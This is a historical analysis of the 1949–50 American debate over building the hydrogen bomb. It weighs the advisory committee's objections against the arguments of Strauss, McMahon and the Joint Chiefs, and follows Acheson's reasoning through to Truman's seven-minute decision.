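By DuBridge's estimate of how many fission bombs each Super would replace, a Super with less than about 23 times the energy of one fission bomb would destroy less than the bombs it replaced. This fits the Committee's view that smaller Supers had no chance of being economical, and Fermi and Rabi's remark that the weapon was an advantage only if it had at least 100 times the energy of a fission bomb.

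The largest Super looks efficient in the table, but only if there is something to destroy across the whole area. DuBridge thought that thirty atomic bombs could be about as effective against any realistic target. Thirty divided by eight is a little under four, and after allowing for other time and effort, he concluded that a Super was only two to three times as efficient for the area destroyed.

In October the Committee's members had written that they could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper or more expensive than fission bombs. In December DuBridge estimated that it would be cheaper, though not by enough to transform American strength. His estimate supports the Committee's doubts but weakens that statement. A supporter of the weapon could have accepted all his figures and still thought it worth having.

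DuBridge conceded that carrying one Super to a target would be easier than carrying thirty atomic bombs, but he thought the bombers would need about the same escort. A ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft, but that would favour the Soviet Union, since the United States had more important port cities. The commissioners made a similar point to Truman. They also told him that building Supers rather than more fission bombs might not greatly increase the area the country could destroy by 1956.

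The two-thirds rule applies only to blast, the best-understood effect. The Committee noted that the radioactive products of a Super would grow in direct proportion to its deuterium. In clear air, the area exposed to dangerous heat also grows faster than the area of blast damage. DuBridge's method would therefore understate how many people a very large bomb might kill, especially outside the target. The Committee saw these wider effects as a further objection to the weapon, but the comparison of costs left out this part of what a Super could do.

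### Could atomic bombs answer a Soviet Super?

The majority argued that, militarily, the United States did not need a Super even if the Soviet Union had one, because American atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reprisal. Fermi and Rabi agreed that the American stockpile was adequate for reprisal.

By the Department of Energy's later count, the United States had 170 atomic weapons in 1949. If each had reached its target and destroyed 7 to 10 square miles, they would have destroyed about 1,200 to 1,700 square miles in total. One or two of the largest Supers could have matched that. The argument therefore depended on the number of Soviet targets and the small gain from destroying the same city several times over, rather than on total area. At DuBridge's upper figure of thirty bombs for each target, 170 weapons would have covered fewer than six targets, though most cities would have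 needed far fewer than thirty. The stockpile was growing quickly, so the argument was sounder for the early 1950s than for the autumn of 1949.

Fermi gave a different argument in December. He thought atomic bombs "could be more selectively and flexibly employed" and that the Super was technically better only for destroying heavy structures on a large scale. That is a strong reason to prefer a mixed stock of fission bombs for fighting a war.

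None of this addressed the psychological value that Bradley had mentioned. The majority argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, but did not discuss how American allies or the American public might behave if only the Soviet Union had it. Galison and Bernstein found a related gap in the minority's position. Fermi and Rabi said that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, yet a conditional renunciation made sense only if the United States would need a Super once the Soviets had one. Fermi and Rabi did not say whether that need would be strategic, diplomatic or psychological.

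### Was the Super morally different from an atomic bomb?

All eight members wrote that using the Super would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They reasoned that its explosion would cover hundreds of square miles, so nobody could confine the damage to a factory or a naval base.

Buckley had raised the obvious difficulty on Saturday. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and the Committee was asking for more of them. Its members also relied on those bombs for retaliation, which would kill a great many civilians. If they accepted killing civilians on that scale as a reprisal, they needed to explain why a larger weapon belonged in what the majority called "a totally different category".

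The advisers had a partial answer. Fission bombs had uses other than destroying cities. A small one could suit a target such as an army or an airfield, and the Committee wanted to develop weapons for that purpose. Hardly any military target covers 150 square miles, so a country that built Supers would be choosing a weapon useful mainly against large cities.

DuBridge gave a better reply in December, because it did not depend on a clear moral line between the two weapons. He wrote that nobody had to prove the atomic bomb moral and the Super immoral, and that if the country's position was already bad, the country should not make it worse.

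Fermi and Rabi argued that the weapon's "very existence", and not only its use, endangered humanity. The advisers also worried about radioactivity. The commissioners told Truman that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but they were still waiting for even a tentative answer on whether this was so. If it was, even someone who accepted bombing enemy cities would have had a serious reason to object, since the victims would include Americans and people in neutral countries.

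The moral case against using the Super was strong, but the case against owning one was less complete because it depended on what ownership would lead to. The moral objection applied fully if an American Super made its use more likely, but the same concern for civilian lives could favour owning one if it prevented a Soviet attack. The Committee needed an account of Soviet behaviour, which it did not have, to choose between these possibilities.

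### Why would the Soviet Union hold back?

The majority expected the Super to harm the United States diplomatically. They wrote that reasonable people everywhere would see such a weapon as an intolerable threat to the human race. DuBridge later said that the atomic bomb had not made the Soviets accept American demands, and that a bigger bomb might mainly help Soviet propaganda. These were plausible guesses, but the Committee offered no evidence from foreign governments or public opinion, and its members had no special expertise in such questions. Henry Smyth, a physicist and one of the commissioners, also thought the Super would damage the country's standing, but he admitted to Truman that he was "keenly aware" of his own lack of special competence in this area.

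The majority ended by arguing that giving up the Super offered the United States a "unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They did not explain why Stalin's government would follow the example. The closest they came was writing that it was "by no means certain" that the weapon could be developed at all, or that the Russians would produce one within a decade.

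The first of these doubts fits poorly with the better than even chance in Part II, though it doesn't strictly contradict it, since a weapon with a 60 percent chance of success could still fail. The six endorsed both statements but relied on the more pessimistic one when they discussed the Soviet danger. If a determined American effort would probably succeed within five years, a Soviet effort of similar quality would probably succeed within ten. The commissioners told Truman that the Soviets could probably build a Super in about the same time as the United States. The majority gave no reason to expect the Soviets to be slower, although American intelligence had just been badly wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb.

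Oppenheimer had a reason for his hope, though he left it out of the report. Alvarez remembered him saying over lunch that Saturday that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, and otherwise would not. In 1954 Oppenheimer explained that he had thought the Soviet atomic program "quite imitative", so it was natural to expect the same of Soviet work on fusion. He also testified that avoiding a race would have been worth giving up a lead of a couple of years. He said Americans were "infinitely more vulnerable" to these weapons and much less likely to use them first.

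This is a better argument than anything on the subject in the majority's opinion. It explains why a country that was ahead might prefer that nobody had the weapon. But a Soviet habit of copying American designs did not show that the Soviets would wait for one to copy. The same incentives that Lawrence and Alvarez had described to McMahon could lead the Soviets to start on their own. By 1954 Oppenheimer himself thought that stopping them had probably been "wholly beyond our power".

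Fermi and Rabi had less need to rely on Soviet goodwill. They thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect another country's progress at an advanced stage of development leading to a test, even without inspectors there. They had good grounds for thinking so, because the Committee believed that nobody could have a reliable Super without a full test, and American aircraft had just picked up debris from a Soviet explosion much smaller than a Super would produce. The commissioners also believed that the United States could detect a first Soviet test of a Super. This gave the pledge some practical force, and later writers developed the idea into a proposal to ban thermonuclear tests.

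The weakness of Fermi and Rabi's proposal was that detection from outside could reveal a test but not the years of calculation and engineering before it. A government that broke the pledge could prepare in secret and be ahead by the time anyone noticed. Fermi and Rabi relied on the atomic stockpile to protect the United States while it caught up, so their proposal was safe only if the stockpile could do that. Even so, theirs was the more defensible of the two opinions, because it gave the Soviet government something specific to accept or refuse and gave the United States a way to detect a violation.

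### The Committee holds to its advice

On 7 November five Committee members (Oppenheimer, Conant, Rabi, Fermi and Smith) and the Committee's secretary, Manley, returned to Washington to discuss the report with the Commission. Lilienthal asked whether a decision against the Super would be irrevocable, and how sound the technical estimates were for both countries. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Smyth found the discussion no clearer than the report. Gordon Dean, another commissioner, came to feel that the meeting was meant to win him over. It ended after six o'clock without a conclusion.

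The Committee reviewed its advice at its regular meeting in early December. On 3 December Oppenheimer told the commissioners that no member wished to change the views in the October report. The members had five weeks to reconsider, so haste alone cannot explain their position.

They also sent the Commission several papers with fuller reasons. Rowe wrote that the public would treat the Super as an absolute weapon and feel a false sense of security. He also feared that it would take resources from fission bombs and help the Soviets develop their own Super. In a memorandum that the majority endorsed, Manley argued that the Super's military advantages did not justify building it, and that American work would inevitably help the Soviet effort.

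These papers and DuBridge's letter made the military case more precise than it had been in October. Rowe and Manley also gave a reason why American work might speed up a Soviet Super, but this did not show that the Soviets would stop without an American program.

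## What was the case for going ahead?

The advocates of the Super argued that the Soviet Union could build one and probably would, whatever the United States did. They thought a Soviet monopoly would be dangerous even if the United States could respond with atomic bombs, and that the government could not plan properly until it knew whether the weapon was possible. Some also objected that a scientific committee was not competent to judge strategy and diplomacy. The advisory committee never had a good answer on Soviet intentions, but it answered the military arguments better. The objection about competence also applied to several of the advocates.

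Most of the case is in papers that reached Truman in November 1949. Dean stated his views in an appendix to the Commission's memorandum of 9 November. McMahon wrote the president a 5,000-word letter with Borden's help. The Joint Chiefs of Staff followed on 23 November and Strauss on 25 November.

### Strauss's eight premises

Strauss told Truman that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He therefore thought it unwise to unilaterally give up any weapon that an enemy was likely to have. He attached a memorandum with eight premises, some much stronger than others.

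Commissioner Lewis Strauss began with the estimate, shared by the General Advisory Committee, that the hydrogen bomb, or Super, had a better than even chance of working. He then inferred from recent Soviet achievements that the Soviets were technically capable of building one. The other commissioners agreed, though the August 1949 test showed only that the Soviets could make a fission bomb. American physicists had thought about the Super for seven years without finding a design that worked.

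His third premise was that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and he quoted George Washington on religion and national morality. This premise added little to his argument, because the United States, whose government was not atheist, had built and used atomic bombs, and any government that expected a weapon to be useful had enough reason to build it.

Strauss added that the Soviets certainly knew the principle of the Super, which was more than six years old. He wrote that developing the weapon might take about two years, so a Soviet project that began some years earlier "may be well along to completion". This was the most alarming and least supported part of the memorandum. The Commission had estimated that development would probably take at least three years, and Strauss gave no evidence that a Soviet project had begun. A Super also needed a fission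 bomb to ignite it, and the Soviet Union had tested its first one only three months before.

His sixth premise was that the United States had always had a policy of being at least as well armed as any other country. He cited a naval ratio of "5:3:3", presumably meaning the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which set the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at 5:5:3. The treaty is a strange precedent for building a new weapon, since it kept the United States level with Britain by limiting everyone's ships.

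Strauss also thought the Super could destroy an army spread over a wide area and might help prevent landings on American shores. The Committee had treated it as a weapon for destroying large cities and wanted small atomic bombs for use against armies, but Strauss did not compare the Super with those smaller bombs. His last premise was that new studies had raised the number of Supers needed to pollute the atmosphere dangerously from about ten to many hundreds. If the studies were right, the Committee's side lost much of its argument that the weapon would harm neutral countries and the country that used it.

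He then argued that the weapon's size alone could not explain why Oppenheimer and Fermi opposed it in 1949, because they had known its scale when they recommended studying it. As evidence, he quoted their wartime scientific panel's estimate of June 1945 that fusion might multiply the energy of a bomb by 1,000 or more.

### Would the Soviet Union build one anyway?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote only that a Super "may" be within Soviet capability, but they stated without qualification that a unilateral American decision against the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". They gave no evidence for the second claim in the memorandum.

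McMahon tried to supply evidence of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, but all of it was inference. He repeated the points about Kapitza and Soviet incentives that he had heard from Lawrence and Alvarez, and added that German scientists in the Soviet Union had long studied the kind of reactor best suited to making tritium. He also thought Moscow would want the prestige of building the bomb first.

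McMahon had a better argument about forecasts. Some of the Super's opponents had correctly predicted from 1945 onward that the Soviets would soon build an atomic bomb by their own efforts, but now they suggested that a Soviet Super might be a decade or more away. He asked why they had abandoned reasoning that had worked so well. The Committee's majority had left the question open.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson reached a similar view with less enthusiasm. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that Acheson was at first as depressed as Oppenheimer and Conant by the prospect of a much larger nuclear competition. Acheson made a point of talking to both men, but he could not understand why they thought Soviet leaders might follow an American example of restraint, and his own advisers all told him to assume the Soviets were going ahead. Bundy, who was sympathetic to arms control, concluded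 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever produced "any solid reasons for this hope". McMahon wrote more harshly that "disarmament by example" suggested "an appeasement psychology".

The advocates could not prove that Stalin had ordered a Super, but they did not need to, because they were asking the president to insure against a danger that nobody could rule out. To answer them, the Committee had to show either that American restraint would make a Soviet Super much less likely, or that the United States would be safe if the Soviets built one anyway. It did not show the first, so the majority's advice depended on the second.

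Fermi and Rabi had a somewhat better argument, because they had asked for a pledge and expected to detect a test by anyone who broke it. McMahon dismissed this as "a mere paper pledge". He said he had been told that distant instruments would not register tritium and deuterium after an explosion. This objection was weak because the fission bomb inside a Super would leave the same kind of debris that American aircraft had just collected, and McMahon admitted that the blast itself would probably reveal the test. His stronger objection was that he saw no advantage in learning that the Soviets had nearly acquired the weapon if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

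### Would a Soviet monopoly matter?

The Joint Chiefs called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable". Dean wrote in the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly in this field". He expected renunciation to have a bad effect on the American people, shake the confidence of friends in Western Europe, and do no good in the Kremlin. As York summarised the advocates' view in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, giving up the bomb would at best make the United States "a second-class power" and at worst amount to surrender.

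The majority of the Committee had already argued that atomic bombs would be an adequate reprisal. McMahon thought this contradicted the rest of their report. He asked why the Super deserved special objection if it could do no more than existing weapons, and he argued that if it was a wholly new order of destruction, its military role would be decisive.

To support this, he calculated that about 23 atomic bombs would destroy as much area as one Super with a reach of 150 square miles, and about 143 would match one that destroyed 1,000. Both figures imply that each atomic bomb would destroy roughly 7 square miles. After a Soviet attack with a few Supers, he wrote, the whole American stockpile "might fall pitifully short" of destroying an equal area in return.

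But comparing the bombs by the area they could destroy was the wrong test. McMahon's letter put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, and acknowledged the argument that the Soviet Union had hardly any other cities that large. At 7 square miles a bomb, it would take about 17 atomic bombs to cover Moscow and 16 to cover Leningrad, or about a fifth of the 1949 stockpile in total. More would have been needed in practice, because many bombers would have failed to get through. Still, the Committee could say without contradiction that the hydrogen bomb was uniquely terrible and that it would add little against the targets that existed.

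McMahon thought there were more targets for a Super than the critics claimed. Soviet industry was growing, and a Super aimed at a city could also destroy the air bases and factories around it. He also listed fleets, armies, oil fields, submarine pens and fortifications along narrow straits as targets. He expected a Super to be easier to deliver than the atomic bombs it replaced, since one estimate put its weight below the maximum load of the B-36 bomber. Nobody had a working design, so his expectation was little better founded than Oppenheimer's remark about the ox cart.

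A Super also needed less accuracy, an advantage the Committee had not discussed. An atomic bomb usually had to explode within a mile or less of its target, while a Super, according to McMahon, could miss by ten miles or more and still destroy it. This was true only of the largest Supers. One that destroyed 1,000 square miles would reach about 18 miles from the explosion, but one that destroyed 150 square miles would reach only about 7, so a ten-mile miss would leave the target outside the area of destruction.

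The strongest argument against the Committee's position was McMahon's account of a surprise attack. He argued that an attacker could use half a dozen Supers against the enemy's largest industrial areas, freeing hundreds of atomic bombs to use against air and sea bases. The victim might then have little left to retaliate with. The Committee had compared how much damage each side's weapons could do, but it had not asked how many American weapons would survive a Soviet attack.

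The danger McMahon described was real but distant, because the Soviet Union was years away from having hundreds of atomic bombs. It was a good reason to protect the retaliatory force, but building an American Super would not have done that. Bombers carrying Supers would have been just as exposed on their airfields as bombers carrying atomic bombs.

The Chiefs added less to the military case than one might expect. They wrote on 23 November that Supers would use ore and production capacity more efficiently for each square mile destroyed, but only "in the high ranges of energy release". DuBridge's calculations for the Committee's side two weeks later agreed. On 13 January 1950 the Chiefs replied to the Committee's military arguments. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes them as telling Truman that the Super would improve American defence as "a potential offensive weapon, a possible deterrent to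 war", a retaliatory weapon and a defensive weapon against enemy forces. This list does not show that atomic bombs could not serve the same purposes.

McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He asked what distinguished Hiroshima from the incendiary raid on Tokyo, which by his figures had killed more people. He also denied that the Super had to be a weapon of genocide, since the United States could warn people to leave a city before attacking it. But elsewhere in the letter he valued the weapon for the shock of destroying so much in a few hours, and giving enough warning to empty a city would remove much of that shock. His point about Tokyo was harder to answer, because the Committee's members were themselves relying on atomic reprisals.

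The Committee had a reasonable reply to the claim that the United States would be militarily helpless, but no reply to Dean's worry about allies and public confidence. Looking back in 1982, Bundy thought that any president who renounced the Super would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets then appeared to get one.

### Did the country need to know whether the weapon was possible?

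The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote of an "imperative necessity" to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible and what it would be like. They thought defence planning, preparations for retaliation and the direction of research depended on the answer. Dean thought it a mistake to renounce a weapon before anyone had precise knowledge of it or had carefully judged its value in deterring or fighting a war.

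This argument could appeal to people who disliked the Super, because the government would learn whether the weapon was feasible before deciding. But if the Committee was right that a full test was needed, the government could find out only by building one. Bundy reports that Acheson accepted much of this. Acheson recognised that if the United States showed the weapon to be feasible, it would probably make more, but he still concluded that it had to find out.

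The Committee was right that there was no easy way to be certain whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, but it did not explain how the armed services should plan against one without knowing. If the United States had not gone ahead, it would presumably have learned the answer from a Soviet test, which the Chiefs wanted to avoid.

But the need for knowledge justified only part of what the advocates wanted. Years of calculation had to precede any test, and the government could have strengthened that work without committing itself to a bomb. Strauss, however, wanted development "at highest priority", and McMahon wanted a crash program. According to Bundy, the Chiefs wanted to go ahead with determination but without a crash program, which put them closer to the Committee than to McMahon on the pace of the work.

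McMahon raised a real difficulty for the Committee's majority. In its weapons program more than a year earlier, the Commission had envisaged a Super by about 1958, and he wrote that nobody in authority had protested. Now that the Soviets had an atomic bomb three years early, he argued, the same people wanted to "mark time" or give up. The charge was unfair to anyone who opposed only a crash program, but it applied to the six who had ruled out the Super altogether.

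The advocates also disagreed about secrecy. The Chiefs thought the United States could keep its work on the Super, and even its decision, secret. McMahon thought this impossible, since the government would be buying large quantities of lithium, building special reactors and bringing famous physicists back to Los Alamos. The Commission also told Truman that the government could not hide a program. If they were right, the Soviets would soon learn of an American program, which gave some support to the Committee's fear that it would speed up the Soviet one.

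### Had the advisers exceeded their competence?

Strauss thought the Commission was competent to advise Truman only on whether the weapon was feasible, how long it would take to develop, and how it compared with atomic bombs in its characteristics and its use of fissionable material. He wanted the Department of Defense to judge its military value and the State Department to judge how friendly nations would react if the United States renounced it. He had wanted the Commission to collect both departments' views before it wrote to the president, but the other commissioners thought Truman would prefer to ask for them himself.

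Strauss was writing about the Commission, but the objection applied more strongly to the Committee, whose legal task was narrower and whose report was weakest on Soviet intentions and foreign opinion.

The members had good reason to discuss these subjects, since the Commission's own questions went beyond physics. Before writing its report, the General Advisory Committee had met Kennan, Bradley, a member of the Commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the decision could not "be separated from considerations of broad national policy", in a passage the Nuclear Museum reproduces. The commissioners similarly defended themselves to Truman, saying they would have been "remiss" to discuss only cost, feasibility and the efficient use of materials.

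Hardly anyone who supported the bomb kept to Strauss's boundary either. Strauss himself gave Truman his opinion of the weapon's tactical uses, although he said he was speaking as an individual, and predicted what the Kremlin would believe. McMahon described how to win a nuclear war, although he admitted that he was "not a professional strategist." The Chiefs declared that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the possible social, psychological and moral objections, although they had no more training than physicists in making that judgment.

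The objection gave Truman a reason to rely on the Committee for technical estimates and to treat its views on diplomacy as those of intelligent laymen. But it was no argument for building the bomb, since a former banker was no better placed than the physicists to predict how Stalin would respond to American restraint.

### The approach to Moscow that Strauss left out

In the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum of 9 November, Dean proposed that the government contact the Kremlin through secret diplomatic channels before going ahead with the Super. Washington would say that it did not wish to develop the weapon, and that the possibility of such a weapon made it urgent for the two countries to agree on international control of all weapons of mass destruction. If the Soviets refused to negotiate in good faith, Washington would publish an account of its efforts.

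According to the memorandum, Dean and Strauss together recommended the same sequence, beginning with a secret approach. If that failed, or if the government felt it could not make the approach soon, they favoured proceeding with the Super, provided the defence establishment agreed, and announcing it publicly.

In his letter to Truman sixteen days later, Strauss did not propose an approach to Moscow. He wrote that the Commission had correctly described him and Dean as being in "substantial accord on the main issue", and recommended going ahead at the highest priority. He made this subject to the State Department's advice on the diplomatic consequences, which left a little room for negotiation. It is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind, because the joint recommendation may have been mostly Dean's. The memorandum states that Strauss took part in preparing it, but he wrote that he had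 joined only in the earlier discussions because he was on the Pacific coast when his colleagues drafted it.

On diplomacy, Dean was closer to some of the Super's opponents than to Strauss. Smyth, one of those opponents, also wanted new negotiations, and he accepted that if they failed, a decision against the bomb might need an early review. Unlike Dean, he wanted the president to begin by publicly deciding not to build the weapon, as a gesture of good faith. He thought this would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss raised a good objection to that in his letter. If the United States renounced the Super and later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. Dean's secret approach avoided this problem because there would be no public promise to break.

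Even McMahon wanted an appeal for international control. He suggested that Truman tell the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union could both build the Super, and use the horror it inspired to turn world opinion against the Kremlin's refusal to accept inspection. But he wanted the crash program to start regardless of the response.

Dean's plan was weak because it required so much of the Soviets, who had been rejecting American proposals for international control since 1946. Dean himself wrote that "the prospect of agreement is not good". Fermi and Rabi's pledge was much narrower. If the government had offered the pledge through Dean's secret channel, it would have had a proposal that the Soviets could accept without opening their territory, and a plan for what to do if they refused. Bundy found that nobody gave Truman an option like this.

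## How did Truman decide, and why did the advice lose?

Truman received the Commission's divided advice on 9 November 1949, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the Super to go ahead. He had accepted the Joint Chiefs' case for it by 19 January. The three officials he had asked for a recommendation did not agree on one until the day of the order, so they influenced its wording more than the decision itself. The advisers lost mainly because they could not convince Secretary of State Acheson that the Soviet Union would hold back. Nobody pressed Truman to consider a course between renouncing the Super and pursuing it.

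### The Commission votes three to two

The Commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Department of Defense, whether to develop a new type of weapon. In their memorandum of 9 November, the commissioners told Truman they thought it their duty to put the question to him because the Super was so destructive. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth recommended against developing it "at this time". Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly and go ahead if that failed.

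The Commission's majority was more flexible than the six Committee members who wanted the United States never to build the weapon, because the three commissioners opposed it only "at this time." Truman could have taken their advice and reversed himself a year later without breaking a promise.

Lilienthal began from what he understood to be Truman's policy of staying strong while working for peace. He counted economic reconstruction in Europe, military aid and the growing atomic stockpile as part of that strength. He did not think the Super would add to it, because the extra damage it could do to the Soviet Union was "not significant". He also expected much of the world to conclude that the United States had given up on peace.

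He also thought Americans already saw atomic bombs as a "relatively cheap and easy solution" to their military problems, and he worried that a bigger bomb would encourage this illusion. The fear was reasonable while the secretary of defense was holding down military spending. But it was an argument for stronger conventional forces, and the country could build both those and the Super.

Smyth doubted that Supers would help the United States militarily over the next five to ten years, even if the Soviets had them. He thought the Soviet atomic bomb had made the 1946 American plan for international control obsolete, and he wanted new negotiations without the threat of a Super. Because he doubted that even the wisest people could predict events, he asked for an early review of any decision against the bomb.

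The commissioners also explained why Truman had to decide soon. Members of the Joint Committee had returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about a top-priority program, and McMahon planned to convene the full committee within weeks. All five commissioners thought public discussion was "inescapable" and also desirable, and they wanted Truman to start it with a statement of the essential facts. Otherwise, they feared, the country would learn about the Super from leaks and inflammatory speeches. Truman went against this unanimous advice and kept the subject secret.

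Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, blames Lilienthal for failing to lead his divided commission. Lilienthal was tired after a summer of congressional hearings and wanted to leave government. He also regarded Strauss as a dirty fighter who took disagreements to powerful people outside the commission. Bundy found that Lilienthal did not look for a middle ground, though the memorandum suggests there was one. Dean and Smyth both wanted new talks with Moscow, and a chairman might have combined their plans into a proposal four commissioners could sign.

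### Three men and a secret

The secret was already out when the commissioners wrote. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee, had appeared on television and denounced people who wanted to give America's atomic secrets to the Russians. To illustrate the danger, he described what he called "the thing that's top secret", according to The Spectator (1950). Officials hoped no one had noticed, and almost no one did for more than two weeks.

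A news story on 18 November revealed that the government was considering the hydrogen bomb. Truman promptly renewed his order of secrecy, as the historian Barton Bernstein recounts in the Foreign Service Journal (1983). The next day Truman asked Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal to advise him as a Special Committee of the National Security Council.

Rear Admiral Robert Dennison, Truman's naval aide, had suggested that the three consult a working staff of people like Kennan, Oppenheimer, Conant and General Lauris Norstad. They got departmental officials instead. Bundy suspects that someone wanted "a safer, more controllable process". He offers no direct evidence, but whether or not anyone intended it, the scientists who had written the advice had no part in preparing the recommendation to Truman.

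The Special Committee met only twice. At the first meeting, on 22 December, Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly that Acheson decided to work out an agreement by talking to each separately, which made him the most important of the committee's three members.

Johnson's department wanted the Super, but the Commission's staff waited weeks for answers when they asked what the armed forces would do with it. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (1969) that the Pentagon's studies eventually identified two kinds of target: strategic airfields that atomic bombs could not put out of action, and enemy troops massed on the battlefield in divisional strength.

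Arneson also recalled that Johnson was torn between cutting military spending and paying for a costly new program, and that he avoided the problem for a time by doubting that the Soviets had really tested an atomic bomb. Bernstein, however, thinks Johnson favoured the Super partly because it seemed cheap. Strauss spent a good deal of time keeping Johnson firm in his support, but never made his case to Acheson or anyone else at the State Department.

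### How Acheson made up his mind

Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer, Conant and Lilienthal, who all opposed the Super. Within his own department he heard the case against it from Kennan, who argued that Soviet leaders relied mainly on subversion, political action and economic pressure to expand their power. Kennan doubted that they would start an atomic war and thought they would not build a Super if the United States did not. He pressed this view with what Arneson called "evangelical zeal", but Acheson flatly rejected it.

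Kennan also wanted a sincere attempt at international control of atomic energy, but he could not devise a plan that both governments would likely accept. He thought his own government did not really want one, because it relied on atomic bombs to make up for its weakness on land.

Acheson asked Paul Nitze, who was about to replace Kennan as head of policy planning, for a critique. Nitze agreed with Kennan that the country needed stronger conventional forces. On the Super he reasoned in five steps:

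1. If tests showed that the weapon was impossible, the world would probably be better off, but only extensive testing could show that.
2. If it looked possible, the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union was working on it.
3. American work would probably speed up Soviet work.
4. For strategic and diplomatic reasons, the United States could not let the Soviets get ahead.
5. The United States should therefore test whether the weapon was feasible.

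In the third step Nitze accepted one of the Committee's main warnings but recommended going ahead anyway. The argument then depended on the fourth step, which someone could reject if they believed, as the Committee did, that atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super. Acheson did not believe this. He expected a Soviet monopoly to severely damage American foreign policy as well as the military balance.

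Arneson later told the Truman Library that he, Acheson, Nitze and Adrian Fisher, the department's legal adviser, never had to persuade one another and that they all thought there "really wasn't any choice". He remembered Acheson as the most flexible of the four, and Acheson does seem to have tried to understand the other side. After listening to Oppenheimer as carefully as he could, Acheson asked an associate, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?"

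Over the Christmas weekend Acheson concluded that the country could hardly put off testing whether the Super was feasible, and that it also had to re-examine its whole military position, especially its conventional forces. The second conclusion came partly from the Super's opponents Conant, Kennan and Lilienthal, who had all complained that the country relied too heavily on nuclear weapons.

### Truman stops waiting

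In mid-January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and then James Reston of The New York Times, published substantial accounts of the debate without taking a side. Truman was furious with the Alsops, whom he called "the sop sisters", and he wanted to decide before a public argument forced him to.

By 19 January, Truman had read a paper from the Joint Chiefs that Johnson had sent directly to him. That day he let Acheson know that the Chiefs' position "made good sense" and that he hoped for an early report. Acheson's staff had not yet finished the paper meant to help Truman decide.

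Arneson drafted that paper, and with Acheson's approval it went to the other members on 24 January. It set out three options: speed up work to find out whether the Super was feasible, continue research at the existing rate, or stop work altogether.

The paper described the drawbacks fairly. An accelerated program would take some care and refinement away from the smaller, lighter fission bombs then under development, though not enough to rule it out. A program that also prepared for quantity production would seriously harm fission bomb output, but Arneson wrote that there appeared to be "no advocates" for one. This was strange, because two months earlier McMahon had sent Truman 5,000 words in favour of a crash program. Within weeks of the paper, Johnson and the Joint Chiefs were asking for quantity production too.

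Arneson also addressed the suggestion that Truman wait until the Soviet Union had been asked to give up the Super too. He thought negotiations on atomic control would probably take at least a year and a half to two years. Waiting that long, without assurance that the Soviets had also stopped work, would make them more likely to get the Super first. A ban would not give enough assurance to be worth having without proper safeguards, and those would require the Soviets to open their territory, which they had always refused to do.

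This answer leaves out the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed, which relied on detecting a Soviet test from outside the country. The commissioners also thought such detection was possible. Arneson could have raised McMahon's objection that a test would come too late to serve as a warning, but he did not mention detection in the text he published.

Acheson approved a paper that considered mutual renunciation and rejected it, but the paper left out the best feature of the Fermi-Rabi proposal. Bundy's statement that there is no evidence Acheson ever studied the proposal therefore needs a small correction.

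### The meeting of 31 January

The Special Committee met for the second time at eleven in the morning on 31 January, in the old State, War and Navy building next to the White House. Smyth came with Lilienthal, and Johnson brought three aides. Acheson proposed that they work from the State Department's draft, and nobody objected. It contained four recommendations to the president:

- The Commission should find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a pace that it would set jointly with the Department of Defense.
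- The president should put off any decision on producing such weapons beyond what a test required.
- The secretaries of state and defense should re-examine the country's aims in peace and war, and its strategic plans, in light of Soviet nuclear capabilities.
- The president should announce that the work would continue, and officials should release nothing further without his approval.

Johnson objected to the second recommendation, and Acheson removed it. This did not authorise anyone to produce the bomb, but it left no explicit statement that Truman had yet to decide whether to produce it. In the version of the staff paper that Arneson published, he warned that after a successful test the pressures to produce and stockpile Supers would be "virtually irresistible". The same passage, as quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, reads "greatly increased", so someone probably softened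 it before the paper was final.

Lilienthal pleaded strongly for a fundamental review of military policy. Arneson, sitting beside Acheson, had no patience with this. The third recommendation already called for a review, and Arneson wrote, "What more did he want?"

Lilienthal wanted the review done before Truman ordered the work. After that, the reviewers could advise on how the Super should fit into American strategy, but it would be too late to advise on whether to seek it. According to Lilienthal's memorandum of the meeting, Acheson replied that Congress would not wait. Also, only the secretaries of state and defense would conduct the review, so the Commission, which would have to build the weapon, had no formal part in deciding its purpose.

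Lilienthal also spoke of "A Pact for Human Survival", under which the United States would renounce the hydrogen bomb and the Soviets would open their borders. Arneson thought this naive after years of failed talks at the United Nations. His impatience is easier to understand here, since opening their borders was the concession the Soviets had most consistently refused.

In the end Lilienthal signed the recommendations. He may have felt that the promised review was the most he could get, but his signature made the report to Truman unanimous even though the committee was divided.

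### Seven minutes with the president

The three men walked to the White House at about 12:30. Truman approved their two pages of recommendations at once. When Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, Truman cut him short. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Bundy adds that Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

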